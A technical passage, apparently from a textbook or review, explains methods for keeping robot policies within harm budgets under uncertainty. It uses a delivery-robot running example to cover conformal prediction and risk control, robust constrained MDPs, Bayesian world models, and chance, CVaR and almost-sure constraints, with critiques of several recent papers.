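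Designers can calibrate both a single collision probability and a learned model of the world. For a model, calibration means, for example, that its 90% range for a pedestrian's next position contains the true position 90% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early work on this kind of calibration. More recent methods for safe control often use conformal prediction, which puts a margin around a model's predictions without requiring the model's probabilities to be right.

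### Conformal prediction

To put a margin around a forecast of a pedestrian's position, a designer takes four steps:

1. Collect a *calibration set* of n cases that the forecaster hasn't trained on.
2. Give each case a *score* that is high when the forecast was poor, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the *quantile*, and α is the permitted share of misses.
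4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

With 99 cases and α = 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest error, and the circle contains the next pedestrian with a probability of at least 95%. The proof requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Poor forecasts make the circle larger, but the guarantee still holds.

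Independent encounters under unchanged conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of one encounter are not, nor are encounters before and after a change of policy. The guarantee also holds only on average over all situations. If 5% of encounters happen beside vans, a circle that contains the pedestrian 97% of the time in the open but only 57% of the time beside vans still reaches 95% overall.

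The robot doesn't always need the circle to contain the pedestrian. If someone walks away from the robot's path faster than predicted, the forecast is wrong but the robot's plan is still safe. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) therefore score each past case by how much a planner would have had to shrink its set of permitted actions to remove every unsafe one. A harmless forecast error needs no extra shrinkage. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability that all actions in the resulting set are safe is at least 1 − α. Bao and colleagues report that these sets leave more room for useful actions.

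### A conformal limit on expected loss

A guarantee about how often a prediction is right doesn't limit expected harm. If one trip in 10,000 causes a serious injury, the prediction "no injuries" is right 99.99% of the time, even if that injury rate exceeds the harm budget. *Conformal risk control*, which Bao and colleagues credit to Angelopoulos and co-authors (2024), limits the average loss instead.

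The designer chooses a setting λ that makes the robot more cautious as it rises, such as the minimum clearance from pedestrians. Let ℓᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration trip i at that setting, between 0 and 1. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

(ℓ₁(λ) + ℓ₂(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next trip. If the trips are exchangeable and a higher λ never increases the loss, the expected loss on the next trip is at most α.

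For the delivery robot, the loss is 1 if a trip causes a serious injury and 0 if not, and α is 1 in 10,000. Even if no calibration trip causes a serious injury, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so the rule requires at least 9,999 trips. One injury raises the minimum to 19,999. If the loss counted serious injuries and a trip could cause up to three, the added 1 would become 3, and the rule would require at least 29,999 trips without a serious injury.

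Conformal risk control needs at least 9,999 trips, a third of the 30,000 needed for 95% confidence, because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected, so it doesn't give 95% confidence that this particular robot meets its budget. For example, a robot that seriously injures someone on 3 of every 10,000 trips would complete 9,999 trips without a serious injury about 5% of the time.

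The rule also requires each calibration trip's loss at every clearance setting. A real trip shows the loss at only one clearance, so the designer has to replay the trip in a simulator to estimate the loss at the others. If the loss is p̂ × h instead of recorded injuries, the guarantee limits only the estimated harm.

### When a new policy changes the data

Training a new policy breaks exchangeability because the calibration trips came from an old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by reweighting the old trips. If the new policy takes an action four times as often as the old one in the same situation, each old example of that action counts four times.

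They warn against picking the most aggressive candidate policy that looks safe, which would invite the optimizer's curse. Their method starts from a policy that already meets the limit and moves gradually towards the new one. For each action a, the blended policy is proportional to

min(π_new(a), β × π_safe(a)).

The policy stays safe at a low β and acts more like the new policy as β rises. The method raises β in steps and stops before the first value at which the reweighted risk, plus an allowance for the next case, exceeds the limit.

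The allowance grows with the largest weight, so policies that differ more from the safe policy need more data. In the table, the delivery robot passes people fast 5% of the time under its safe policy and 60% of the time under its new one. The last column gives the smallest number of injury-free trips needed to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, if 5% of the passes recorded under the safe policy were fast.

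| β | Share of fast passes | Weight of an old fast pass | Injury-free trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 5% | 1 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 39,996 |
| 4 | 33% | 6.7 | 66,660 |
| 12 | 60% | 12 | 119,988 |

Prinster and colleagues prove that, with exact weights,

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. This is a weak guarantee for rare injuries. With B = 1 and α = 0.0001, an ε of just 1% raises the bound to 0.0101, about 100 times the budget. In practice they also approximate the weights, because the exact ones take too long to compute.

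The experiments used much looser limits than a harm budget, and none involved a robot moving among people. In one, a program chose which data to learn from, and the method kept its rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target on three datasets. That target is 2,000 times the delivery robot's budget. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial task resembling protein design. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on forbidden sequences.

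Long trips make reweighting harder because the weights multiply from step to step. If each of 100 actions on a trip is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the whole trip has a weight of about 13,800. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, call this the curse of horizon. They combine a few observed steps with a learned forecast of the rest, and weight the starting points instead of whole trips. Their guarantee holds only approximately, for large amounts of data, and depends on the forecast. A critic that understates later harm can also weaken the guarantee.

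Prinster and colleagues also assume that the situations stay the same. But a robot's earlier actions partly determine which situations it meets later, and people may behave differently once they are used to robots, so reweighting actions alone doesn't correct for every change.

### Adjusting the margin while the robot moves

*Adaptive* conformal prediction changes the margin as new errors arrive. After each step it updates the miss level α that sets the quantile:

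next α = current α + δ × (target α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if not. With a target of 5% and δ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level balances at one miss in 20.

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) uses such a margin while a robot learns how its movements work. A function h(x), unrelated to severity, is positive when the robot is outside an obstacle and negative when it is inside. The safety condition requires h after the next step to be at least half its current value. If h is now 1.0 and the margin for error is 0.10, the robot may take an action only if it predicts a next value of at least 0.60.

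The experiments used a simulated mobile robot near a fixed obstacle and a simulated pendulum, with a 5% target. Each of ten learning runs lasted 50 episodes, and no violations were reported with any of the three learned models. Versions of the mobile robot without the conformal margin hit the obstacle. With the margin, the robot's smallest clearance averaged only 1% to 3% of the obstacle's radius, depending on the model.

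These results are better than the guarantee requires. With a 5% miss rate, the mobile robot could break its safety condition on 15 of an episode's 300 steps. The update controls only the long-run share of misses, although Zhou and colleagues claim 95% safety at each step. Starting from α = 5% with δ = 0.01, the update allows a miss rate of up to 7% over 300 steps. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation allows about 35 in 10,000.

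In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use adaptive margins to train robots to move through crowds. They draw circles of adaptive size around people's predicted positions and limit how far the robot intrudes into them over a trip. Their policy collided in 2.9% of simulated runs, compared with 5.9% for a policy that received the circle sizes but was trained without the limit.

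Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, note that such circles sometimes contain too few of the true positions when a crowd behaves in unfamiliar ways. They use ellipses that stretch in the direction of the largest errors. The ellipses contained the true position 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often, with 60% less area. In unfamiliar crowds, the full method lowered collision rates by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points compared with earlier methods. Both teams set budgets in units of intrusion or a combined safety cost, so we can't tell from either budget how many injuries it allows.

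### A calibrated trigger for a fallback

A robot can also keep its trained policy but switch to a safer one whenever danger seems too likely. Kim and colleagues calibrated a trigger for this switch on a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. Before each movement, a learned model predicted what would happen and estimated the probability of a spill at each predicted moment. The arm stopped if the highest of these probabilities reached a threshold.

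A model that used only camera images badly underestimated the danger, giving a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues left these probabilities uncorrected and used 50 recorded movements that caused spills to choose the threshold, so that the arm would carry out at most 12% of such movements. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest probability the model gave these 50 movements. A new spill falls below this threshold with a probability of at most 6/51, or 11.8%, provided that old and new spills are exchangeable.

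| Model | Threshold | Full bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials. Both models let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials, close to the 12% target. Calibration made the arm safer but didn't help it detect whether the bottle was full, so the camera-only model got close to the target by stopping most pours, including 82% of the harmless ones from an empty bottle.

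The guarantee covers the share of dangerous movements that the trigger misses, not how often the policy attempts them. Suppose the delivery robot plans a dangerous pass on 1 of every 1,000 trips, the trigger misses 12% of these passes, and half of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. The expected harm is 0.00006 per trip, within the budget of 0.0001. If retraining raises the share of trips with dangerous plans to 1 in 100, the expected harm is six times the budget, even if the trigger still catches 88% of them. The retrained policy may also find dangerous passes that the model rates as safe, so the designer has to recalibrate the trigger on failures from the new policy. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% would take at least 99 such failures, and any collisions with people would have to be simulated or staged with dummies.

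The fallback also has to work. Stopping is enough for an arm with a bottle, but a drone can't stop safely if its motors have failed. In Kim and colleagues' wax experiment, the safe action was to lift the pan, but the controller trained only on colour images failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials. The researchers then trained its model to predict infrared images as well, although the robot still had only the colour camera when it ran. The new controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials, usually earlier than necessary.

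## Planning against a range of possible probabilities

Data often narrow a failure probability to a range instead of a single value. If 2 of 2,000 fast passes end in a collision, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but at 95% confidence the true probability could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Robust planning requires the policy to meet its harm budget at every value in the range.

### The robust limit

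A *robust CMDP* replaces the single model of the world with an *uncertainty set*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines this as the set of all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The policy must

maximise the lowest E[total reward] over all models in the set

subject to the highest E[total cost] over all models in the set ≤ d.

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) also define a version that uses the worst case only for the limit and maximises the ordinary expected reward. They recommend it where model errors affect the cost much more than the reward. For the delivery robot, the two versions give the same result because the collision probability changes only the harm.

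If the collision probability of a fast pass could be as high as 3 in 1,000, the robust policy is the one already calculated for a true probability of 3 in 1,000. Under this policy, the robot goes fast on 6.0% of trips and earns 6.24 on average, compared with 18.4% and 6.73 under the policy based on the estimate of 1 in 1,000. The table shows the resulting serious injuries per 10,000 trips, for which the budget is one.

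| True collision probability of a fast pass | Policy that trusts 1 in 1,000 | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 2.84 | 1.00 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 4.67 | 1.60 |

Robust planning lowers the robot's score by 0.49 points per trip, two thirds of what it gained by going fast at all. This loss occurs even if the original estimate was right, in which case the robot uses only 40% of its budget.

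### The worst case at every step

On a longer trip, the set covers the probabilities of reaching each next state, and the algorithm has to find the worst combination. It can work backwards one step at a time:

V(s) = c + γ × highest average of V(s′) that the set allows.

V(s) is the worst-case future cost from state s, c is the cost of the current step, and s′ is the next state. Suppose a robot approaches a blind corner, with costs measured in serious injuries per million trips. Its budget is 100, and the current step costs 1. The future cost is 10 if the pavement beyond the corner is clear and 510 if someone is there. With a 10% chance that someone is there, the expected total without discounting is 61. If that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the recursion uses 15% and the total is 86. Mankowitz and colleagues show that repeating this calculation for all states converges to a single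 answer when the discount factor γ is below 1.

The recursion finds the worst model separately for each state and action. It is exact only if the set allows every combination of these models, an assumption called *rectangularity*. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) describes this as a game in which the environment observes the agent's action before choosing the probabilities.

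Rectangularity can greatly exaggerate the danger. Suppose a trip passes a school and a park, and the neighbourhood's children are always at one or the other. Expected harm per million trips is 80 where the children are and 10 at the other place, so the total is 90, which is within the policy's budget. A rectangular set allows the children to be in both places at once, which raises the worst-case total to 160. Some researchers use a weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, which lets the designer link the probabilities for different actions in the same state. That doesn't help here, because the school and the park are different states.

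### Choosing the set

The simplest set of possible probabilities gives each one an interval. In *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, Varagapriya (2025) writes each transition probability as an observed value plus an error between two bounds. The errors after each action must add up to zero so that the probabilities still add up to 1. A further constraint can keep the errors inside an ellipsoid, which excludes cases where many of them are extreme at once.

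*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) deals with the same problem by capping the total error. Suppose a trip includes ten crossings, each with an estimated harm of 5 per million trips that could be too low by up to 10. If all ten estimates are off by the full amount, the trip's harm is 150 per million. With a cap of 30 on the total error, the most harm possible is 80, which is within the budget of 100. The designer has to justify the cap, since one faulty sensor could make the estimates wrong at all ten crossings.

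Chow and colleagues developed this method for a swarm of robots that must meet a deadline but fail more often at higher speeds. Only the constraint's costs are uncertain in their problem, so it remains a linear programme and is easy to solve. The delivery robot's problem is equally easy, because p̂ appears only in the cost. Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem much harder. Varagapriya converts that harder problem into a non-convex programme and considers only policies that depend on the current state, although this can exclude the best policy.

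Other sets contain every model within some distance of the best estimate. The measure of distance matters a great deal for rare events. The table compares three sets that all allow a collision probability of up to 3 in 1,000 for a fast pass. One uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

| Uncertainty set | Highest probability for a slow pass | Fast trips allowed | Average reward |
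|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for fast passes only | 1 in 10,000 | 6.0% | 6.24 |
| KL divergence of up to 0.0013 for each pass | 9.5 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 6.01 |
| Error of up to 0.002 for each pass | 21 in 10,000 | No policy meets the budget | – |

An error of 0.002 triples the probability for a fast pass but multiplies the probability for a slow one by 21. Even a robot that always goes slowly would then cause up to 2.1 serious injuries per 10,000 trips. Using one radius for all actions is convenient, but it increases the probabilities for the safest actions by the largest factor.

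Using KL divergence to define the set of models has a weakness. Any model within a finite KL divergence of the best estimate must give zero probability to events that the estimate rules out. For example, if simulated children never turn round under the best estimate, they never do under any other model in the set.

*Contamination* sets allow any event. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) defines them as sets of models that follow the best estimate with weight 1 − R and an arbitrary distribution with weight R. The worst case puts all of R on the most harmful state. At the blind corner, that might be a state where a high-speed collision is certain to happen, with an expected harm of 500,000 per million trips. With R at 1%, the worst-case expected harm of approaching the corner rises from 61 to about 5,060, or 50 times the budget. R would have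 to be below about 1 in 13,000 for the robot to be allowed near the corner.

Computing time also affects the choice of set. For problems without a cost limit, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives fast methods for evaluating a policy's worst case when distance is measured by the sum of the errors or the largest error, and proves that the calculation is hard for some other distances. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, is also a robust limit for a particular kind of set.

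### Why the multiplier can fail

The model that gives the lowest reward may not be the one that gives the most harm. For example, a crowded pavement makes the robot wait, which delays it without hurting anyone. On an almost empty pavement, the robot can drive fast and could hit a child who runs out. The algorithm therefore has to find the worst model for reward and the worst model for harm separately, and both can change whenever the policy changes.

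For a CMDP with known probabilities, the multiplier method relies on *strong duality*, the property that the lowest value of g(λ) equals the best reward within the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robust CMDP can lack this property.

Their example has two states, which could stand for a robot working or charging. The robot earns 1 for each step of work and nothing while it charges, and the limit requires a minimum amount of charging. When the robot tries to charge, it reaches the charger with a probability between 25% and 75%, and it returns to work after one step there. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the robot then loses the most work, while the worst case for charging is 25%. The table gives the discounted totals that each policy can guarantee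 with γ = 0.5.

| How often the robot tries to charge | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0 |
| 47% of working steps | 1.70 | 0.111 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.222 |

If the requirement is 0.111, the best policy that follows the same rule at every step tries to charge 47% of the time. But no multiplier leads to this policy. At λ = 2.45, never charging and always trying to charge both score 1.73 on the Lagrangian, while the 47% policy scores 1.70. With a lower λ the robot never charges, and with a higher one it always tries to. This differs from the original delivery robot problem, where all mixes of fast and slow tied with the two extremes at the right multiplier.

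Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22 between the two values, but they calculated it for a charging requirement of 1. No policy can guarantee more than 0.222, so that figure is meaningless. With the achievable requirement of 0.111, the gap is 0.027, which still proves their point.

The robot can close this gap by tossing a coin once before each trip to decide whether to never charge or always try to. This guarantees a reward of 1.73 and meets the requirement on average. Strong duality thus depends partly on how the policy is allowed to randomise, and Ma and colleagues cite a proof that it holds for a different class of policies. They also point out that a multiplier algorithm may still find a good policy when there is a gap.

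The robust delivery robot can safely use a multiplier. Its worst model under every policy is the one with 3 collisions per 1,000 fast passes, so the designers can enter that figure as p̂ and train as usual.

### Rectified robust policy optimization

Ma and colleagues' algorithm has no multiplier. It keeps a target d₀ for the reward and repeats these steps, where δ is a small tolerance:

1. Estimate the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost of the current policy.
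2. If the cost is above the limit by more than δ, change the policy to reduce the cost.
3. If the cost is acceptable but the reward is more than δ below d₀, change the policy to increase the reward.
4. If both are acceptable, store the policy and set d₀ to its reward.

The algorithm returns the acceptable policy with the highest reward. An older method also alternates between reward and cost, but it can oscillate near the limit and picks its final policy at random from those it found. In a test on a simulated running robot, the older method's final policies varied much more in reward than the new algorithm's.

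Step 4 of the published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged. If the software followed this exactly, the policy would stop improving as soon as it was acceptable, so the software presumably also takes a step towards higher reward.

Ma and colleagues prove that the excess cost and the loss of reward both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. But more training can't reduce them below a level proportional to c, the largest difference between the next-state probabilities of any two models in the set. For the delivery robot, c is 0.002, which is 20 times the harm budget, so the guarantee is of little use unless the constant of proportionality is very small. An earlier version of the proof omitted the term with c, and a public discussion of the paper exposed the mistake. According to Ma and colleagues, a rival method by Kitamura and co-authors has no such limit. But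 it needs about 16 times as many updates to halve its error, while Ma and colleagues' method needs four times as many.

### Tests with altered physics

Mankowitz and colleagues ran some of the earliest experiments on cost limits in altered simulators. Their tasks included balancing a pole on a moving cart and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk. For each task they trained policies with three altered versions of the simulator and tested them on nine or ten others, with changes to properties such as the pole's mass or the length of the walker's torso.

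During training, the robot acted only in the unaltered simulator. After each action, the altered versions of the simulator calculated what the next state would have been. The cost critic then used the next state with the highest predicted cost, and the reward critic used the one with the lowest predicted reward. The table gives average results in the unfamiliar simulators for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The highest possible reward was 1,000, and the excess is the average cost above the limit.

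| Worst case applied to | D4PG: reward, excess | DMPO: reward, excess |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673, 0.18 | 599, 0.19 |
| Reward | 708, 0.17 | 686, 0.19 |
| Limit | 684, 0.11 | 674, 0.12 |
| Reward and limit | 734, 0.10 | 752, 0.10 |

Applying the worst case to both the reward and the limit cut the excess by almost half. It also raised the reward, because the altered simulators had made the ordinary policies worse at the task. But the limits that Mankowitz and colleagues list for their example tasks are only 0.1 and 0.115, so even the best policies averaged about twice the limit. On one walking task, however, the robust policies stayed so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues called them possibly too conservative.

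The remaining excess is probably due in part to the altered simulators supplying only single next states. The robot never ran a whole episode with a heavier pole, so it never reached the situations that a heavier pole leads to. Sun and colleagues add that the method updates the policy as if the worst model stayed fixed, so there's no proof that each update improves the worst case.

Their own algorithm first looks for a policy near the current one with a higher worst-case reward, then moves it to the nearest policy that meets the worst-case limit. It calculates a separate worst-case model for each of these two steps. They tested it on the small problems in which the ordinary method broke its limit, and on Point Gather, a simulated task in which a robot collects objects under a safety constraint. With random noise added to the environment, it earned much more reward than two non-robust methods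 and satisfied the constraint.

Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on how far each update can break the limit. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a permitted policy change of δ = 0.01, one term of the bound alone is at least 300,000, although the discounted total can't exceed 100. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the algorithm than the theorem is.

Ma and colleagues tested their method in a grid of 24 squares, where moves always succeeded in training but could slip in testing. A short path to the target ran past obstacles, and a longer one avoided them. The robust policy took the longer path, while the non-robust policy took the short one and could exceed its cost limit when moves slipped. A KL set would not have helped here, because slipping had zero probability in training, so the set would have contained only the training grid.

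In a second test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06. When Ma and colleagues raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003, the robust policy broke the speed limit much less often. On the simulated running robot, their algorithm outperformed a robust multiplier method while staying within the limit on energy use. They present these results as graphs, so the exact margins are hard to state. All three groups used costs that occur often enough to learn from, and none of their tests included rare injuries to people.

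### Sampling possible worlds

A designer can also generate the set from data. In the Bayesian approach, an algorithm learns many models that all fit the data reasonably well, and the differences between them represent the uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, the models give similar probabilities, so the range narrows without anyone choosing a radius.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) uses this approach in an algorithm called LAMBDA. LAMBDA trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and approximates the range of network parameters that fit the data. It then samples several sets of parameters and simulates the same policy from the same starting point with each set. The highest cost estimated across these simulations must stay within the limit. LAMBDA also uses the highest estimated reward, because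 this optimism encourages the robot to try new behaviour while the pessimistic cost estimate restrains it.

Suppose five sampled models give the delivery robot's fast pass collision probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.7 in 1,000. Planning with their average would allow 12.3% of trips to be fast, while planning with the highest would allow 6.7%.

LAMBDA met the cost limit on all six tasks of a Safety Gym benchmark, with only small camera images as input. But As and colleagues assume that the true model lies within the range of models they sample from, and their five samples cover this range poorly. Even if the distribution they sample from represents the uncertainty perfectly, the true cost of a given policy is higher than all five estimates one time in six. Reducing that to one time in 20 takes 19 samples. The risk is greater if training reuses the same samples, because training favours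 policies that happen to look safe in all of them.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods like LAMBDA replace the true worst case with a heuristic and so lose their theoretical guarantee. Their algorithm requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in every sampled model:

expected cost in each sample ≤ d − ζ × √n × T² × C / σ.

Here ζ is the largest error in the best sample's predictions, n is the number of quantities that describe the state, T is the number of steps, C is the highest possible cost per step and σ is the size of the random disturbances. If at least one sample is that close to the truth, the policy meets the original limit in the real world. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close enough, about 3,000 samples give 95% confidence that at least one is.

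The margin is too wide for a small harm budget. For a trip of 100 steps with one position coordinate, random disturbances of 0.1 metres and a maximum cost of 0.5 serious injuries, the margin is 50,000 × ζ. To keep the margin to half of the delivery robot's budget, one sampled model would have to predict positions to within a billionth of a metre. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice.

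The algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode on two tasks, a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. A version that applied the limit only to the average model broke it on both tasks. A real remote-controlled race car also learned to drive around a pile of tyres, starting from a model fitted to recorded drives. Here the limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that used an average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The car used an ensemble of neural networks, which the safety proof doesn't cover.

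*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) increases each step's cost by an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty, rather than searching for the worst sample. This takes less computation, but Vignola and colleagues argue that such penalties can make a policy too cautious.

### Where the range itself goes wrong

A robust limit protects people only if the set includes the true probability or comes close to it. If the true collision probability of a fast pass is 5 in 1,000, the robust delivery robot causes 1.6 times the permitted harm, which is far better than 4.67 times but still breaks the operator's promise. Mankowitz and colleagues note that designers commonly choose the set by hand from their knowledge of the machine, so a designer who hasn't thought of icy pavements is unlikely to include them.

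Training also makes errors in the range more harmful, because the policy will favour options whose upper limits are too low, as it favoured routes with understated risk. Suppose the robot can choose among 100 gaps between pedestrians and obstacles, and the designers give each gap its own upper limit at 95% confidence. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, about five will be, and the policy will favour those gaps. To be 95% confident that all 100 limits hold, the designers need 99.95% confidence in each. Showing that a collision probability is at most 1 in 1,000 then takes about 7,600 collision-free passes per gap instead of 3,000.

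If the set of possible probabilities is wide enough, it rules out every policy. Suppose the designers have watched only 1,000 slow passes, all without a collision. Their range still extends to 3 in 1,000, so a robot that always went slowly could cause three times the permitted harm. They would need 3,000 collision-free slow passes before even that policy met the limit. Until then, the only permitted option is not to use the robot. Vignola and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires a starting policy that meets the limit with room to spare in every model of the initial set.

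Because of probability dilution, the highest collision probability in a set can come from an intermediate spread. Suppose the earlier pedestrian's predicted position is 2 metres away and the spread could be anything from 0.5 to 4 metres. The estimated collision probability is at most 1.7% at either end of this range but reaches 5.9% in between. A planner that checks only the widest spread, or only the two ends, would understate the worst case by a factor of more than three.

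The planner therefore has to search the range. In this example, checking seven spreads from 0.5 to 4 metres, each about 1.4 times the last, comes very close to finding the peak collision probability. Trevisan and colleagues' planner would then have to compute 56,000 collision probabilities per update instead of 8,000.

The worst spread also differs from person to person. For someone whose predicted position is directly in the robot's path, the narrowest spread is the worst. A rectangular set combines the worst spread for each person, even if one camera tracks everyone and its error affects them all alike. If the designers know that everyone has the same spread, they can add the expected harm to all pedestrians at each of the seven spreads and use the highest total.

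## Limits on the worst outcomes instead of the average

Robust planning protects an average against wrong probabilities, but harm can be spread unevenly even when the average is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a very small decision problem. At each step, a machine can go left or right. Going left earns one point, does one unit of damage and leaves the machine where it was. Going right ends the episode. If the average damage may not exceed 5, the best policy with no memory of past damage is to go left with probability 5/6 every time. The average damage is then 5, but one episode in six has none, one in three has more than 5 units, and about one in 15 has at least 15.

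Going left exactly five times and then right earns the same average reward for the same average damage, so an average limit gives no reason to prefer it. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives a shorter example. A machine has two chances to move, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The average total cost may not exceed 1.8. The best policy moves with 90% probability at each chance, so in 81% of episodes it moves twice and its total cost is 2, which is above the limit.

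Designers can choose among three stricter kinds of limit:

- A *chance constraint* caps the probability that a trip includes any failure.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) caps the average cost of the worst fraction α of trips.
- An *almost-sure* limit requires the total cost of a trip to stay under a threshold with probability one.

The table applies them to two invented drones that each cause an average of one injury per 10,000 flights. Drone A injures one person on 1 in 10,000 flights. Drone B falls into a crowd on 1 in 1,000,000 flights and injures 100 people.

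| Measure | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per flight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of any injury | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of flights | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 | 10 |
| Most injuries on one flight | 1 | 100 |

Under a chance constraint, drone B counts as a hundred times safer. CVaR at the common setting of α = 10% is the same for both drones, because the worst 10% of flights include all the harm that either drone does. Whenever fewer than a fraction α of flights cause any harm, CVaR equals the average harm divided by α. CVaR is higher for drone B than for drone A only if α is below 1 in 10,000.

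### Limits that hold on every trip

A policy under an almost-sure limit has to keep track of how much damage it may still do. Castellano and colleagues add this remaining budget to the state and calculate the smallest budget k that makes an action safe:

k(s, a) = highest value, over all possible next states s′, of [damage + lowest k(s′, a′)].

Damage is 1 if the step could cause any harm and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with k at zero everywhere and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The machine may then take an action only if its remaining budget is at least that action's k. In the example, going right needs a budget of 0 and going left needs 1, so a machine with a budget of 5 goes left five times and then right.

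The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, so errors in the size of a probability don't matter. Suppose the designers believe going left does damage 60% of the time, when in fact it always does. A policy with an average limit of 5 goes left 89% of the time and does 8.3 units of damage on average. The almost-sure policy stops after the fifth unit in either case.

An outcome with an estimated probability of zero is a different matter, because the calculation ignores it. Castellano and colleagues show how many tries of each action in each state are enough to observe every possible outcome:

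(1/μ) × ln(2S²A / δ),

where μ is the smallest probability of any possible outcome, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of missing something. With 100 states, two actions, δ = 5% and a μ of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 136,000 tries. In a related paper, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable. The learner discovers that an action is unsafe only when it does damage, which takes 1/μ tries on average.

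An almost-sure limit is useless for the delivery robot, which passes one person per trip. Both a fast and a slow pass can injure that person, so a limit of zero injuries forbids both. A limit of one injury permits both, so the robot goes fast every time. This kind of limit suits quantities that build up while the machine can still stop, such as battery drain or seconds spent too close to people.

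### Limits on the chance of any failure

*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) defines a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if it stays within a set of safe states for a whole trip with probability at least 1 − δ. Training can again use a multiplier, this time as a bonus for each trip that is safe throughout. But each trip then gives only one result, safe or unsafe, for all its actions, so the estimated effect of any one action is very noisy. On long trips, learning can be slow or fail.

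Instead of limiting the chance of any unsafe step to δ, a common substitute limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. The substitute is less noisy and always at least as strict, because the chance of any unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them. It can be far too strict, though. If every lapse lasts ten steps and δ is 1%, it permits a lapse on only 1 trip in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100.

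Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that gives the bonus at each step if the last few steps were all safe. On six simulated tasks, they report a better trade-off between reward and safety than with either extreme. But their proof requires a threshold that can be stricter than both. With trips of 100 steps and a window of 50, a ten-step lapse in the middle makes all 51 windows unsafe, so the threshold permits such a lapse on only 1 trip in 5,100. The training algorithm avoids this problem by adjusting the multiplier according to the share of whole trips that were safe.

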